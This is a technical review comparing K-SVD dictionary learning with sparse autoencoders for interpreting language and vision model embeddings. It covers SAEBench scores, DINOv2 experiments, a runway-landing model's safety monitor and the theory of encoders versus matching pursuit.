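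**Automatic interpretability** tests whether a language model can use a short description of an atom to predict when the atom is active. For 1,000 atoms per dictionary, GPT-4o-mini reads text excerpts in which the atom is active and writes a description. It then gets 14 other excerpts, four that activate the atom and ten random ones, and uses the description to predict which ones activate the atom. The score is the share of correct predictions.

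A judge who always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, so only scores well above that are informative. Even a good score doesn't show that an atom reflects something the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights, and the resulting atoms scored only slightly lower than those from the real model, possibly because an atom that just activates on a particular word is easy to describe in either model.

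Negative coefficients also complicate this test for K-SVD. SAEBench chooses the excerpts with the highest coefficients, which suits SAEs, but a K-SVD atom whose strongest coefficients are negative needs its sign reversed first. Valentin and colleagues describe this correction for their vision experiments but not for the language models. If they left it out, the judge would not have seen the excerpts with the strongest coefficients for some atoms, which could explain part of K-SVD's low scores.

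### Finding known concepts

**Sparse probing** starts from concepts that people have labelled. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks cover professions, product types, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each text, the test averages every atom's coefficient over the tokens. It picks the atom whose average differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple classifier on that average alone and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. Other versions of the test use two and five atoms.

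High accuracy means that a single atom tracks the concept, though with thousands of atoms to choose from, one may fit by luck. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the scores of different SAEs lay within a narrow range, so the test barely separates good dictionaries from mediocre ones. K-SVD may lose some accuracy in the averaging step, because positive and negative coefficients of the same atom can cancel.

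**Absorption** occurs when a specific atom takes over part of the role of a more general one. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, the "short" atom can include the S direction, and the code then needs one fewer coefficient because the general atom can stay inactive. Someone who used the general atom to find words starting with S would then miss "short".

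To measure absorption, SAEBench trains a linear classifier for each first letter and treats the classifier's direction as the true direction of that letter. It uses sparse probing to find the main atoms for the letter. For each word, it compares how much the main atoms and the other atoms contribute in the letter's direction. If the main atoms contribute 6 units and the others contribute 3, the absorbed share is 3/(3 + 6), or a third. The published score is 1 minus the average share, so higher is better.

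The test covers only spelling, and dictionaries may behave differently with other hierarchies, such as animals and their species. A dictionary can also score well on the test for the wrong reason. In the first version of the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found little absorption in ReLU SAEs. After they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. They believe the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their atoms were never active.

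### Removing and replacing concepts

**Spurious correlation removal** tests whether we can delete one concept and leave another intact. We train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. We then set the coefficients of the atoms most closely related to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, and a classifier trained on the right concept reaches 95%, the score is (80 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 0.5.

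A high score means that a small group of atoms contains most of the gender information and little else. The score depends on the group's size, which is 20 atoms in SAEBench's main results. A dictionary that divides gender among 50 precise atoms can score lower than one with a single broad atom, even if the 50 are easier to understand. The test measures the effect on a separate classifier, not on the language model's own output.

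**RAVEL**, the attribute separation test, does evaluate the model's output. It measures whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing the others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The test computes the codes of "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's coefficients into the code of Paris, and inserts the resulting reconstruction into the model. It uses 7,000 examples to learn which atoms' coefficients to copy for each attribute. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

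Copying no atoms would leave every fact unchanged, giving about 0 for the first number, 1 for the second and 0.5 on average. The baseline for the average score is therefore 0.5. Because the test learns which atoms to copy, a high score can come from combining many well-chosen atoms, so it doesn't show that one atom represents "country".

### Results

Valentin and colleagues report the language-model scores only in plots, so the results below are comparisons rather than exact values. These results are for Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms.

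| Test | DB-KSVD against the ReLU SAE | DB-KSVD against newer SAEs | Effect of Matryoshka structuring on DB-KSVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | about level | slightly worse |
| Automatic interpretability | worse | worse | better |
| Absorption | better | about level | better |
| Sparse probing | better, with one exception | about level | none reported |
| Spurious correlation removal | better | about level | slightly worse |
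| RAVEL | better | about level | none reported |

In their blog post, Valentin and colleagues call DB-KSVD competitive on all six tests, but the paper makes an exception for automatic interpretability. This exception is serious because the method is meant to find directions that people can name. Valentin and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate atoms cause the weaker result.

Beating the ReLU SAE is a modest achievement. In SAEBench's own results for larger dictionaries, the ReLU SAE came last among the SAE types on absorption, spurious correlation removal, RAVEL and loss recovered. The newer SAEs are a more relevant comparison, and DB-KSVD at best matches them.

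Matryoshka structuring involves a trade-off, and Valentin and colleagues say that Matryoshka SAEs show similar trends. SAEBench's results agree for loss recovered and absorption, but not for spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 atoms were the best type of SAE on that test, whereas the structuring made DB-KSVD slightly worse. Dictionary size may explain the difference, since Karvonen and colleagues note that the advantages of Matryoshka SAEs can shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries.

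With 16,384 atoms, the results for loss recovered, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and RAVEL follow the same pattern as before. But Matryoshka structuring no longer clearly improves automatic interpretability, and both versions of DB-KSVD now have less absorption than almost all the SAEs. Their low absorption is notable because absorption in most SAEs gets worse as the dictionary grows.

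The pattern is again similar on Pythia-160M for five of the tests. There is no comparison for RAVEL because Valentin and colleagues could not find the SAEs' results. Pythia adds less support than a second model normally would. Karvonen and colleagues warn that several tests depend on the model having learned concepts such as professions and spelling well, which is less likely in a model this small.

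### How fair the comparison is

Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, about 190 times as many as the 2.6 million embeddings used for DB-KSVD. It is impressive that DB-KSVD performs comparably with so little data, but this doesn't prove that K-SVD needs less data than an SAE. When Karvonen and colleagues followed two SAE types through training, many scores were close to their final level by 50 million tokens. Nobody has compared K-SVD and SAEs after the same number of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 atoms after only 5 million tokens, so a comparison with roughly equal data should be feasible.

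Comparing DB-KSVD with an SAE trained on equally little data matters most for absorption. Karvonen and colleagues note in their 2024 post that absorption increases with training time. DB-KSVD's good result with 16,384 atoms may therefore come partly from its short training, and such an SAE might do just as well.

The dictionary sizes also make it easier for DB-KSVD to appear as good as SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found clearer differences between SAE types with 65,000 atoms than with 4,000 or 16,000. If good and average SAEs score nearly the same at the smaller sizes, a new method with a similar score could be good or average.

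Valentin and colleagues report no repeated runs from different random starting atoms, so we cannot tell which small differences are real. The blog post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, by a researcher who had helped to build a different SAE benchmark, describes SAEBench scores as noisy. According to the post, a reliable comparison needs several random seeds and several values of k, and different tests often give conflicting results. The researcher estimates that properly evaluating a single change to an SAE can easily cost over $1,000 in computing. For DB-KSVD, testing would take most of the time, because learning a small dictionary takes a few minutes, while the SAEBench tests take about an hour per dictionary on one consumer GPU, after almost two hours of setup.

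The comparison also used only one layer of each model. In SAEBench's tests of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, scores varied substantially between layers of the same model, so the results for layer 12 may not hold for layers 5 or 19.

Nearly all the direct evidence on K-SVD for transformer embeddings comes from the group that developed DB-KSVD. The group used a public benchmark and other people's SAEs, which limits how much it could favour its own method, but it still decided how to train and code the K-SVD dictionaries. No other group seems to have repeated the language-model tests.

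### Independent tests of similar methods

The closest independent evidence comes from methods that, like K-SVD, search for each code separately, but that update the atoms by gradient descent. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method, ConSDL, with six types of SAE. ConSDL searches with FISTA, the iterative algorithm that Yun and colleagues applied to BERT. One of the SAEs, MP-SAE, replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, which makes its codes the most similar to K-SVD's.

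They trained every method three times on 500 million tokens and tested it on 113 probing tasks. The table shows the scores for dictionaries of 12,288 atoms with about 128 active per token. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Method | Pythia-160M, one atom | Pythia-160M, five atoms | GPT-2 Small, one atom | GPT-2 Small, five atoms |
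|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

ConSDL performed about as well as the SAEs, which is consistent with the results for DB-KSVD. MP-SAE was clearly worse, and the scores hardly varied between the three runs. This is a reason to be cautious about using matching pursuit on language models, although DB-KSVD didn't show a similar weakness on SAEBench's probing tasks.

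Vafaii and colleagues had better results on Gemma-2-2B with their iterative method, BeFOND. It estimates the probability that each atom is present, and lets atoms that explain the same part of an embedding compete. It scored higher than every SAE they tested, on both sparse probing and RAVEL. With 524,288 atoms, it needed about 6 million tokens to match the sparse probing score of Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion.

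The result makes it more plausible that a method without a trained encoder can learn good atoms from a few million embeddings. But BeFOND, unlike K-SVD, also adjusts its learning so that it learns rare features as fast as common ones.

### What it is worth to match an SAE

Matching SAEs is only weak evidence for a method if SAEs find few real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by preventing SAEs from learning properly. In one version, the atoms stayed fixed at their random starting directions, and training could adjust only the encoder. In a milder version, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A third version fixed the encoder's directions instead.

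Korznikov and colleagues trained these SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms and 500 million tokens. The restricted SAEs came close to the fully trained ones, with headline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. They conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

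The milder version is less random than it sounds, because its atoms can still learn a good deal about a feature. An atom may consist of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a new direction at right angles to it, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the new direction. That is far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions. The version with completely fixed atoms is a stricter check. It scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training, and it explained much less of the variance. But on sparse probing with 225 active atoms, fixed atoms and full training both scored 0.70.

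DB-KSVD's sparse probing scores are therefore weak evidence that it has found real features, while its RAVEL scores are somewhat stronger evidence. K-SVD needs the same kind of check. The obvious baseline is to keep the random starting atoms, code the embeddings with matching pursuit and run the same tests. Valentin and colleagues don't report this baseline, so we don't know how much of each score comes from the learned atoms and how much from the search for codes.

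Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The TopK SAE recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its lead to its strict limit on the number of coefficients. K-SVD also has such a limit, but they did not test it.

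Another standard is performance on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE codes with ordinary classifiers trained directly on the embeddings. The comparison covered 113 datasets and included conditions where interpretable features might help, such as very few examples or incorrect labels. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

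Korznikov and colleagues cite two more negative results from 2025. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE classifiers were worse than ordinary linear ones at recognising harmful requests of a kind not seen in training. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods, including changing the prompt, steered a model's output better than SAEs did. In a similar comparison on RAVEL in SAEBench, a supervised method that learns its own directions reaches 0.87, well above the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

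These comparisons all involve a concept that somebody has already chosen and can supply examples of. For such a concept, a linear classifier on the embeddings is the sensible first choice, and neither an SAE nor K-SVD is likely to improve on it. A learned dictionary is more useful when we don't yet know which concepts to look for. SAEs have an advantage over simple alternatives here, since Karvonen and colleagues found SAE atoms much easier to describe than neurons, principal components or single coordinates. The evidence for K-SVD is weakest for this use, because automatic interpretability is the one test on which it did worse than the SAEs.

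## Testing and using the atoms of vision models

Valentin and colleagues compared K-SVD with an SAE on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on images without labels. The results partly reversed those on text. K-SVD's atoms scored higher than the SAE's on automatic interpretability, where they had scored lower on Gemma-2-2B, but they scored lower when a single atom had to identify a known concept.

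### The DINOv2 experiment

The data came from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. For each image, Valentin and colleagues saved the whole-image embedding, which has 384 dimensions in DINOv2-S and 768 in the larger DINOv2-B. They learned dictionaries of 4,096 atoms with k set to 16, 32 and 64, and trained TopK SAEs for comparison.

The tests used matching pursuit instead of the SAE's own encoder to compute the codes for both dictionaries, so the experiment compares two sets of atoms, not two complete methods. This makes a difference easier to interpret, but the SAE's scores may not reflect how it performs in normal use. The choice may also favour K-SVD, which fits its atoms to codes from matching pursuit, while an SAE fits its atoms to codes from its encoder.

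SAEBench has no established equivalent for vision, so the group adapted three of its measures. They replaced loss recovered with variance explained because DINOv2 does not predict a next token.

Sparse probing works as it does for language models, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known concepts. The score is the average accuracy across classes, using one, two or five atoms per class. Only about one image in a thousand belongs to a given class, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 99.9% of the time on the full dataset. The reported accuracies are well below that, so the group presumably balanced the examples, in which case guessing would be right 50% of the time.

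To score interpretability automatically, the group gave GPT-4o-mini the eight images with an atom's strongest coefficients, after any sign reversal, and had it write a short description of what they share. CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in the same embedding space, then rated how well the description matched 100 other images, half with the atom's next-strongest coefficients and half chosen at random. The score is the Spearman correlation between CLIP's ratings and the atom's coefficients, which compares only their rank order. The group averaged this score over the 100 atoms whose coefficients varied most.

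This score has a practical ceiling, and even a score of 0.80 may show only that the phrase separates an atom's strongest images from random ones, which is a fairly easy task. Suppose an atom is inactive on all 50 random images, and CLIP rates every strongly activating image above every random one but orders the images within each group arbitrarily. The covariance of the two rankings is then 625. The variance is 833 for CLIP's ranks and 729 for the coefficients' ranks, which is lower because the 50 random images are tied at zero. The correlation is therefore 625/√(833 × 729), or about 0.80.

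### Results

Each cell gives the SAE's score first and K-SVD's second.

| Model | k | Variance explained | Automatic interpretability | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.781 / 0.796 | 0.907 / 0.833 | 0.961 / 0.948 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.723 / 0.817 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.963 / 0.952 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.866 / 0.942 | 0.694 / 0.803 | 0.924 / 0.861 | 0.963 / 0.952 |
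| DINOv2-B | 16 | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.794 / 0.804 | 0.924 / 0.846 | 0.972 / 0.965 |
| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.797 / 0.802 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.972 / 0.969 |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.833 / 0.874 | 0.778 / 0.803 | 0.942 / 0.926 | 0.974 / 0.970 |

K-SVD explains more of the variance than the SAE in all six settings. The advantage is largest for the small model at k = 64, where K-SVD leaves 5.8% unexplained and the SAE leaves 13.4%. On that model, K-SVD with 32 coefficients does slightly better than the SAE with 64.

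K-SVD also scores higher than the SAE in every comparison of automatic interpretability, but on DINOv2-B the margin is at most 0.025. On DINOv2-S the margin grows from 0.015 to 0.109 as k increases, mainly because the SAE's score falls. Valentin and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be less suited to embeddings with fewer dimensions. Two models are not much evidence for this, especially since the smaller model's dictionary also has twice as many atoms per dimension. The comparison includes only one type of SAE, and they report no repeated runs.

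K-SVD's interpretability scores vary only between 0.796 and 0.817. Valentin and colleagues think the explanations are "topping out" because the dictionaries for different k produce very similar groups of images for DINOv2's dominant features. The ceiling of about 0.80 is a simpler explanation. If most descriptions already separate the two groups of images, the test cannot show whether one K-SVD dictionary is better than another.

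The result does not show that K-SVD's atoms are easier to interpret in vision than in language, because the two tests use different judges and scores. The vision test also covered only the 100 most variable atoms, about 2% of the dictionary, and the rest could be much harder to describe.

### One concept, several atoms

K-SVD is clearly weaker than the SAE in single-atom probing. With DINOv2-S and k = 16, its accuracy is 7.4 percentage points lower. The gap shrinks to 3.9 points with two atoms per class and 1.3 points with five. Valentin and colleagues conclude that the SAE isolates individual concepts better, but that several K-SVD atoms together can represent a class nearly as well.

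For example, suppose one atom is active for 70% of spaniel images and never for anything else. On a balanced test, a classifier that uses this atom gets 70% of the spaniels and all the other images right, for an accuracy of 85%. If a second atom is active for another 20% of the spaniels, using both raises accuracy to 95%. The dictionary contains almost all the information needed to recognise a spaniel, but anyone who relies on the first atom alone to detect spaniels will miss 30% of them.

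The rule for selecting atoms may account for part of the gap. With K-SVD, the best atom for a class may have strongly negative coefficients for that class. Selecting the atom with the highest average coefficient would miss it, but selecting the one with the largest difference in either direction would not. The description of the test does not specify which rule the group used, but it would be easy to run the test with both.

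SAEs also split visual concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE atoms with human labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. For each label, they looked for the atom that was active on the same images, then for a group of up to three atoms that together covered those images better. The groups matched the labels more closely than single atoms did for all four types of SAE. A label such as "striped belly" might need one atom for stripes and another for bellies.

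Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching atoms switched on or off. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of the birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, and the researchers recommend moderate sizes. The DINOv2 experiment tested only one size, 4,096 atoms, which was the largest that Klotz and colleagues tried, so smaller K-SVD dictionaries would be worth testing too.

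K-SVD's better reconstruction and its weaker individual atoms may have the same cause. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats a sparse code as a compressed message whose size is the number of active atoms. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* to argue that, at a fixed number of active atoms, the dictionary that reconstructs best may be one whose atoms combine pieces of several concepts.

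An ordinary SAE codes each image patch separately, so it may use different atoms for neighbouring patches of the same lawn. A modified SAE, tested on the patch embeddings of DINOv2-B, encourages neighbouring patches to share atoms. For each labelled object or region type, the test compared the F1 score of the best single atom with that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. The best atoms of an ordinary TopK SAE reached 57.5% of the classifier's score, and those of the modified SAE reached 65.4%. But the modified SAE reconstructed the embeddings less accurately, mostly in fine local detail.

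Better reconstruction does not always make atoms less interpretable. On artificial data, one of the four SAE types that Mencattini and colleagues modified improved at both reconstruction and finding the true concepts. They did not test K-SVD, though, and its higher variance explained is not by itself a reason to expect more meaningful atoms. For finding all the images that show a concept, using several atoms is safer than looking for the single best one.

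### What the labels look like

The labels seem most convincing when we start from an atom and look at its strongest images. Valentin and colleagues show atoms labelled "French horns", "Ferrets with close-up facial details" and "Carved Halloween pumpkins with glowing faces", and the images fit these labels.

The labels are less reliable when we start from an image and ask which atoms describe it. The group shows the five most active atoms for three images, using a DINOv2 dictionary with k = 32:

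| Image | Labels of the most active atoms, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Cocker spaniel | Chocolate Labradors; a group of dogs; relaxed dogs in affectionate settings; black puppies; Scottish Terriers |
| Honeycomb | unconventional objects in everyday settings; hexagonal patterns; honeycomb structures; web pages with a lot of text; red stage curtains |
| Velvet | horizontal slats; vibrant abstract patterns; mop heads and cleaning accessories; striped or patterned textiles; long, cylindrical food items |

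The atoms for the spaniel image all have labels about dogs, but three labels give the wrong breed or age, and none is "cocker spaniel". For the honeycomb image, two labels are accurate, but the ones about web pages and curtains don't fit. The velvet image has one reasonable label, which ranks fourth, below "mop heads".

A likely reason is that each label describes only the extreme end of an atom's range. With k = 32, an atom is active for about 10,000 of the 1.3 million images on average, but its label comes from the eight with the largest coefficients. The "mop heads" atom may respond to any soft, stringy or folded texture, and most strongly to mops. Other atoms may only correct for atoms that matching pursuit selected earlier. Anyone who plans to interpret individual codes should also label atoms from images with mid-range coefficients and check whether the two labels agree.

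An atom's consistency can be measured without writing a label. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores an atom by the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. In a survey with 1,000 questions, people chose the more focused of two sets of images and agreed with the score 79% of the time. However, Klotz and colleagues found that the score's average over a whole dictionary was nearly the same for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The score may therefore help to compare two atoms, but its average is a poor way to compare K-SVD with an SAE.

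### A much larger gap on CLIP

K-SVD had a much larger advantage over an SAE in an earlier experiment on CLIP embeddings than in the DINOv2 experiment. In *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025), Valentin, Vanhoucke, Kochenderfer and two other researchers decomposed CLIP embeddings of images from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned photographs. K-SVD recovered about two thirds of the original signal, compared with one sixth for an SAE. On DINOv2, the gap in variance explained is only 2 to 8 percentage points.

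A difference in how the two experiments measure reconstruction cannot explain the gap. If "two thirds of the signal" means a relative error of one third, the squared error is one ninth, so K-SVD would have reproduced about 89% of the embeddings' squared length. By the same calculation, the SAE would have reproduced 31%, which would make the gap larger.

A weak SAE is the more likely explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that SAEs with about 20 active atoms per image explain roughly 67% to 77% of the variance in embeddings from a large CLIP model. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* compares five dictionary learning methods on CLIP and three similar models, and finds that the three SAEs among them give the best balance between reconstruction and sparsity. These projects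 use different images and exact models, but none of their results suggests that CLIP embeddings are unusually hard for SAEs.

The DINOv2 experiment also replaced the SAE's encoder with matching pursuit, so both dictionaries used the same coding method. If the CLIP experiment used the encoder, some of its gap between K-SVD and the SAE may come from the codes rather than the atoms. Either way, the DINOv2 figures are a better guide to what K-SVD's atoms add, because the baseline is a stronger type of SAE.

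### Inside a runway-landing model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses K-SVD as part of a safety argument. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers of machine learning systems for aircraft to monitor how a system represents its situation internally, as well as its inputs and outputs. The study attempts this for a model that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. Other software can then use the corners to work out where the aircraft is.

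The model is a version of DINOv2-S fine-tuned on images of runway approaches. It divides an image into 256 patches and computes a 384-dimensional embedding z for each patch. It has also learned a vector w for each runway corner. To locate a corner, it computes the inner product of w with every patch embedding, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and predicts the corner's position as the weighted average of the patch centres. On test images, the median error is 1.9 pixels.

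This last stage has only 4 × 384 = 1,536 learned numbers, too few to do much recognition itself. The information the model uses to recognize runways therefore has to be in the patch embeddings, which makes them a good target for K-SVD.

This is the small K-SVD run mentioned earlier, with 512 atoms, k = 8 and over 90% of the variance explained. The researchers fitted the dictionary to five embeddings per image: the whole-image embedding and those of the four patches with the most weight in the prediction. Without this selection, background patches would have dominated the dictionary. The 90% figure covers only these selected embeddings, so it does not measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the roughly 250 other patches in each image, whose codes the later analysis also relies on.

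### Separating content from style

The next step is to separate atoms that represent content, such as runway edges and markings, from those that represent style, such as a particular simulator's colours. The images come from four sources: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. All show runway approaches, but they look different. An atom active equally often in all four probably represents something about runways or approaches, while one active mainly in a single source probably represents the look of that source.

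The study measures how much an atom's four activation rates vary using the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An atom that is active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches has a coefficient of 0.14. One that is active in 17%, 1%, 1% and 1% has the same mean but a coefficient of 1.39. The study classifies atoms with coefficients below the median as content and the rest as style.

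The patches that most strongly activate a few hand-picked atoms support the division into content and style. The content atoms respond to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, and the style atoms respond to textures and rendering artefacts. But a median split always labels half the atoms as content, whatever the model has learned. The researchers also point out that a quirk shared by all four sources, such as clear skies, would count as content.

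They then estimate how much the prediction depends on each group. Because z is approximately a sum of atoms, its inner product with w is approximately the sum of xⱼ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ over the active atoms. The reliance score of atom j is

‖W dⱼ‖ × average of |xⱼ|,

where W contains the four corner vectors as rows. The score is high if the atom points in a direction that the last stage reads and has large or frequent coefficients. Content atoms account for 82% of the total, with a standard deviation of 5 points over five training runs.

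This result offers limited reassurance, because the reliance score did not distinguish the model from a less accurate one. The researchers also trained the same model from random weights instead of DINOv2's pretrained weights. Its reliance on content was 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the first model's, but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

50% may not be the right baseline either. Common atoms have higher scores because they are active more often, and they may be more likely to appear at similar rates in all four sources. If so, content atoms would get more than half the total even in a model that treated content and style alike. Atoms can also receive a score without affecting the prediction. If an atom has the same coefficient in every patch, it raises all the inner products for a corner by the same amount, which leaves the weights and the predicted position unchanged.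 A more direct test would be to set each atom's coefficient to zero and measure how far the corners move. The researchers leave this kind of test to future work.

### A monitor that uses 34 atoms

The monitor checks whether the features that the model normally relies on are present. It combines the patch embeddings into one vector, using the same weights as the corner predictions, and codes this vector with at most eight atoms. A logistic regression then receives only a list of which atoms are active, with aⱼ = 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not:

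probability that the prediction is usable = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0.

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The constraints make the monitor cautious, because the probability that a prediction is usable is low by default and active atoms can only raise it. If b is −3, for example, an image with none of the relevant atoms gets a probability of 5%. Two active atoms with weights of 2 and 2.5 raise it to 82%.

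A penalty on the sum of the weights sets most of them to zero. At the setting the study highlights, an average of 34 of the 512 atoms remain, and 78% of these are content atoms. The monitor reaches an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.96, meaning it gives a random usable image a higher probability than a random unusable one 96% of the time.

The researchers made the unusable images by cropping the originals so that all four runway corners were outside the frame, which probably makes them easy to recognise. The monitor is meant for a harder case, where the runway is visible but the model fails to recognise it, perhaps because of haze or an obstruction. The study does not report whether a low probability predicts a large error in the corner positions, which a pilot would need to know.

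The researchers also fitted the dictionary to embeddings from the test images, including the runway images later used to evaluate the monitor. K-SVD used no labels, but its atoms had already adapted to those images. Fitting the dictionary to training images would avoid this problem.

The study does not compare the monitor with an SAE or a simpler detector, so it is unclear how much K-SVD contributes to the 0.96. An obvious baseline is logistic regression on the 384 coordinates of the combined embedding. If that did equally well, the remaining reason to use the atoms would be that they can show an engineer which runway features the model failed to find.

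## Choosing between iterative sparse coding and a trained encoder

K-SVD differs from an SAE in how it fits the atoms and how it computes the codes. We can combine either way of fitting atoms with either way of computing codes. Matching pursuit can compute codes with an SAE's atoms, as in the DINOv2 comparison, and we could train an encoder to predict K-SVD's codes. An encoder is faster and simpler to use, so iterative search is worth the extra time and complexity only if it leads to better codes or better atoms.

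### What a single pass can miss

Given the earlier atoms "programming" at (1, 0) and "coffee" at (0.6, 0.8), the embedding (2, 0) is twice the programming atom. An encoder that scores each atom by its inner product with the embedding would give programming 2 and coffee 1.2. If it keeps both scores, the reconstruction is (2.72, 0.96) and the squared error is 0.72² + 0.96² = 1.44. Matching pursuit also starts with programming, but it subtracts that atom's contribution before it considers coffee, which leaves nothing to reconstruct and an error of zero.

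Training can fix this case because an encoder's weights don't have to equal the atoms. With weights (1, −0.75) for programming and (0, 1.25) for coffee, the scores are 2 and 0. These weights give the right code for every combination of the two atoms.

No such repair works in every case when there are more atoms than dimensions. To encode every sum of two atoms correctly, an encoder must give the programming atom the same score however much of the coffee atom the embedding contains. The weights for each atom therefore need an inner product of 1 with that atom and 0 with all the others. This means WD must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W has only d columns, so WD has rank at most d, which is less than m. A perfect encoder is therefore impossible with either ReLU or TopK.

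We can also calculate the minimum interference. If each atom's encoder weights have an inner product of 1 with the atom itself, their root-mean-square inner product with the other atoms is at least the Welch bound, which is 0.0138 for Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms. With 20 active atoms, coefficients of size 1 and random signs, each score is typically off by about 0.06. Such errors matter little for strong features but can hide weak ones or be mistaken for them. Training can reduce these errors by shifting the interference to pairs of atoms that are rarely active together.

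The amortisation gap is the extra error of an encoder's code compared with the best code for the same dictionary. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) credits O'Neill and colleagues with formalising it in 2025. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for features that are either present or absent. If a feature's atom overlaps another atom that isn't parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates can always give the exact probability that the feature is present.

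An encoder that scores each feature with a fixed weighted sum cannot capture how the evidence for one cause depends on how well another cause explains the same observation. In the paper's example, wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass looks the same. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, which compares each score with all the others.

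A search can also do worse than an encoder. In the earlier example with atoms a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), matching pursuit chose c for the embedding (1, 1, 0) and never corrected the mistake. An encoder with weights (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, 3) gives the correct coefficients, 1, 1 and 0. The amortisation gap compares an encoder's code with the best possible code, which matching pursuit doesn't always find either.

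### The "too strong" objection

Bricken and colleagues worried that an iterative method could find features that the model cannot use. Suppose an embedding contains a weak "coffee" feature and 19 stronger ones. A neuron in the next layer computes a single weighted sum, and interference from the stronger features may hide the coffee feature. Matching pursuit can subtract the 19 stronger features first and then detect it. Someone relying on the matching pursuit code would then count coffee among the features the model represents, even if nothing later in the model responds to it.

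Part of their argument was that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so the network can't be doing it. But K-SVD doesn't solve the problem exactly either, since matching pursuit takes a few dozen simple steps and often misses the best code. A transformer also has many layers after the one we decompose, and together these could remove some of the interference before they use a weak feature. A model could therefore use such features, but this doesn't show that it does.

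A trained encoder doesn't guarantee that the model uses a feature either. The encoder resembles a layer of the model, but it is trained to reconstruct embeddings, not to match what later layers use. SAEs trained on a model with random weights still produced atoms that were almost as easy to describe as those from a trained model.

One compromise is to keep a trained SAE's atoms but replace its encoder with a pursuit algorithm. Lewis Smith takes this approach in a research note that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published alongside Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs*. He considers the objection important, but thinks it applies much less here because the atoms were trained with a one-pass encoder.

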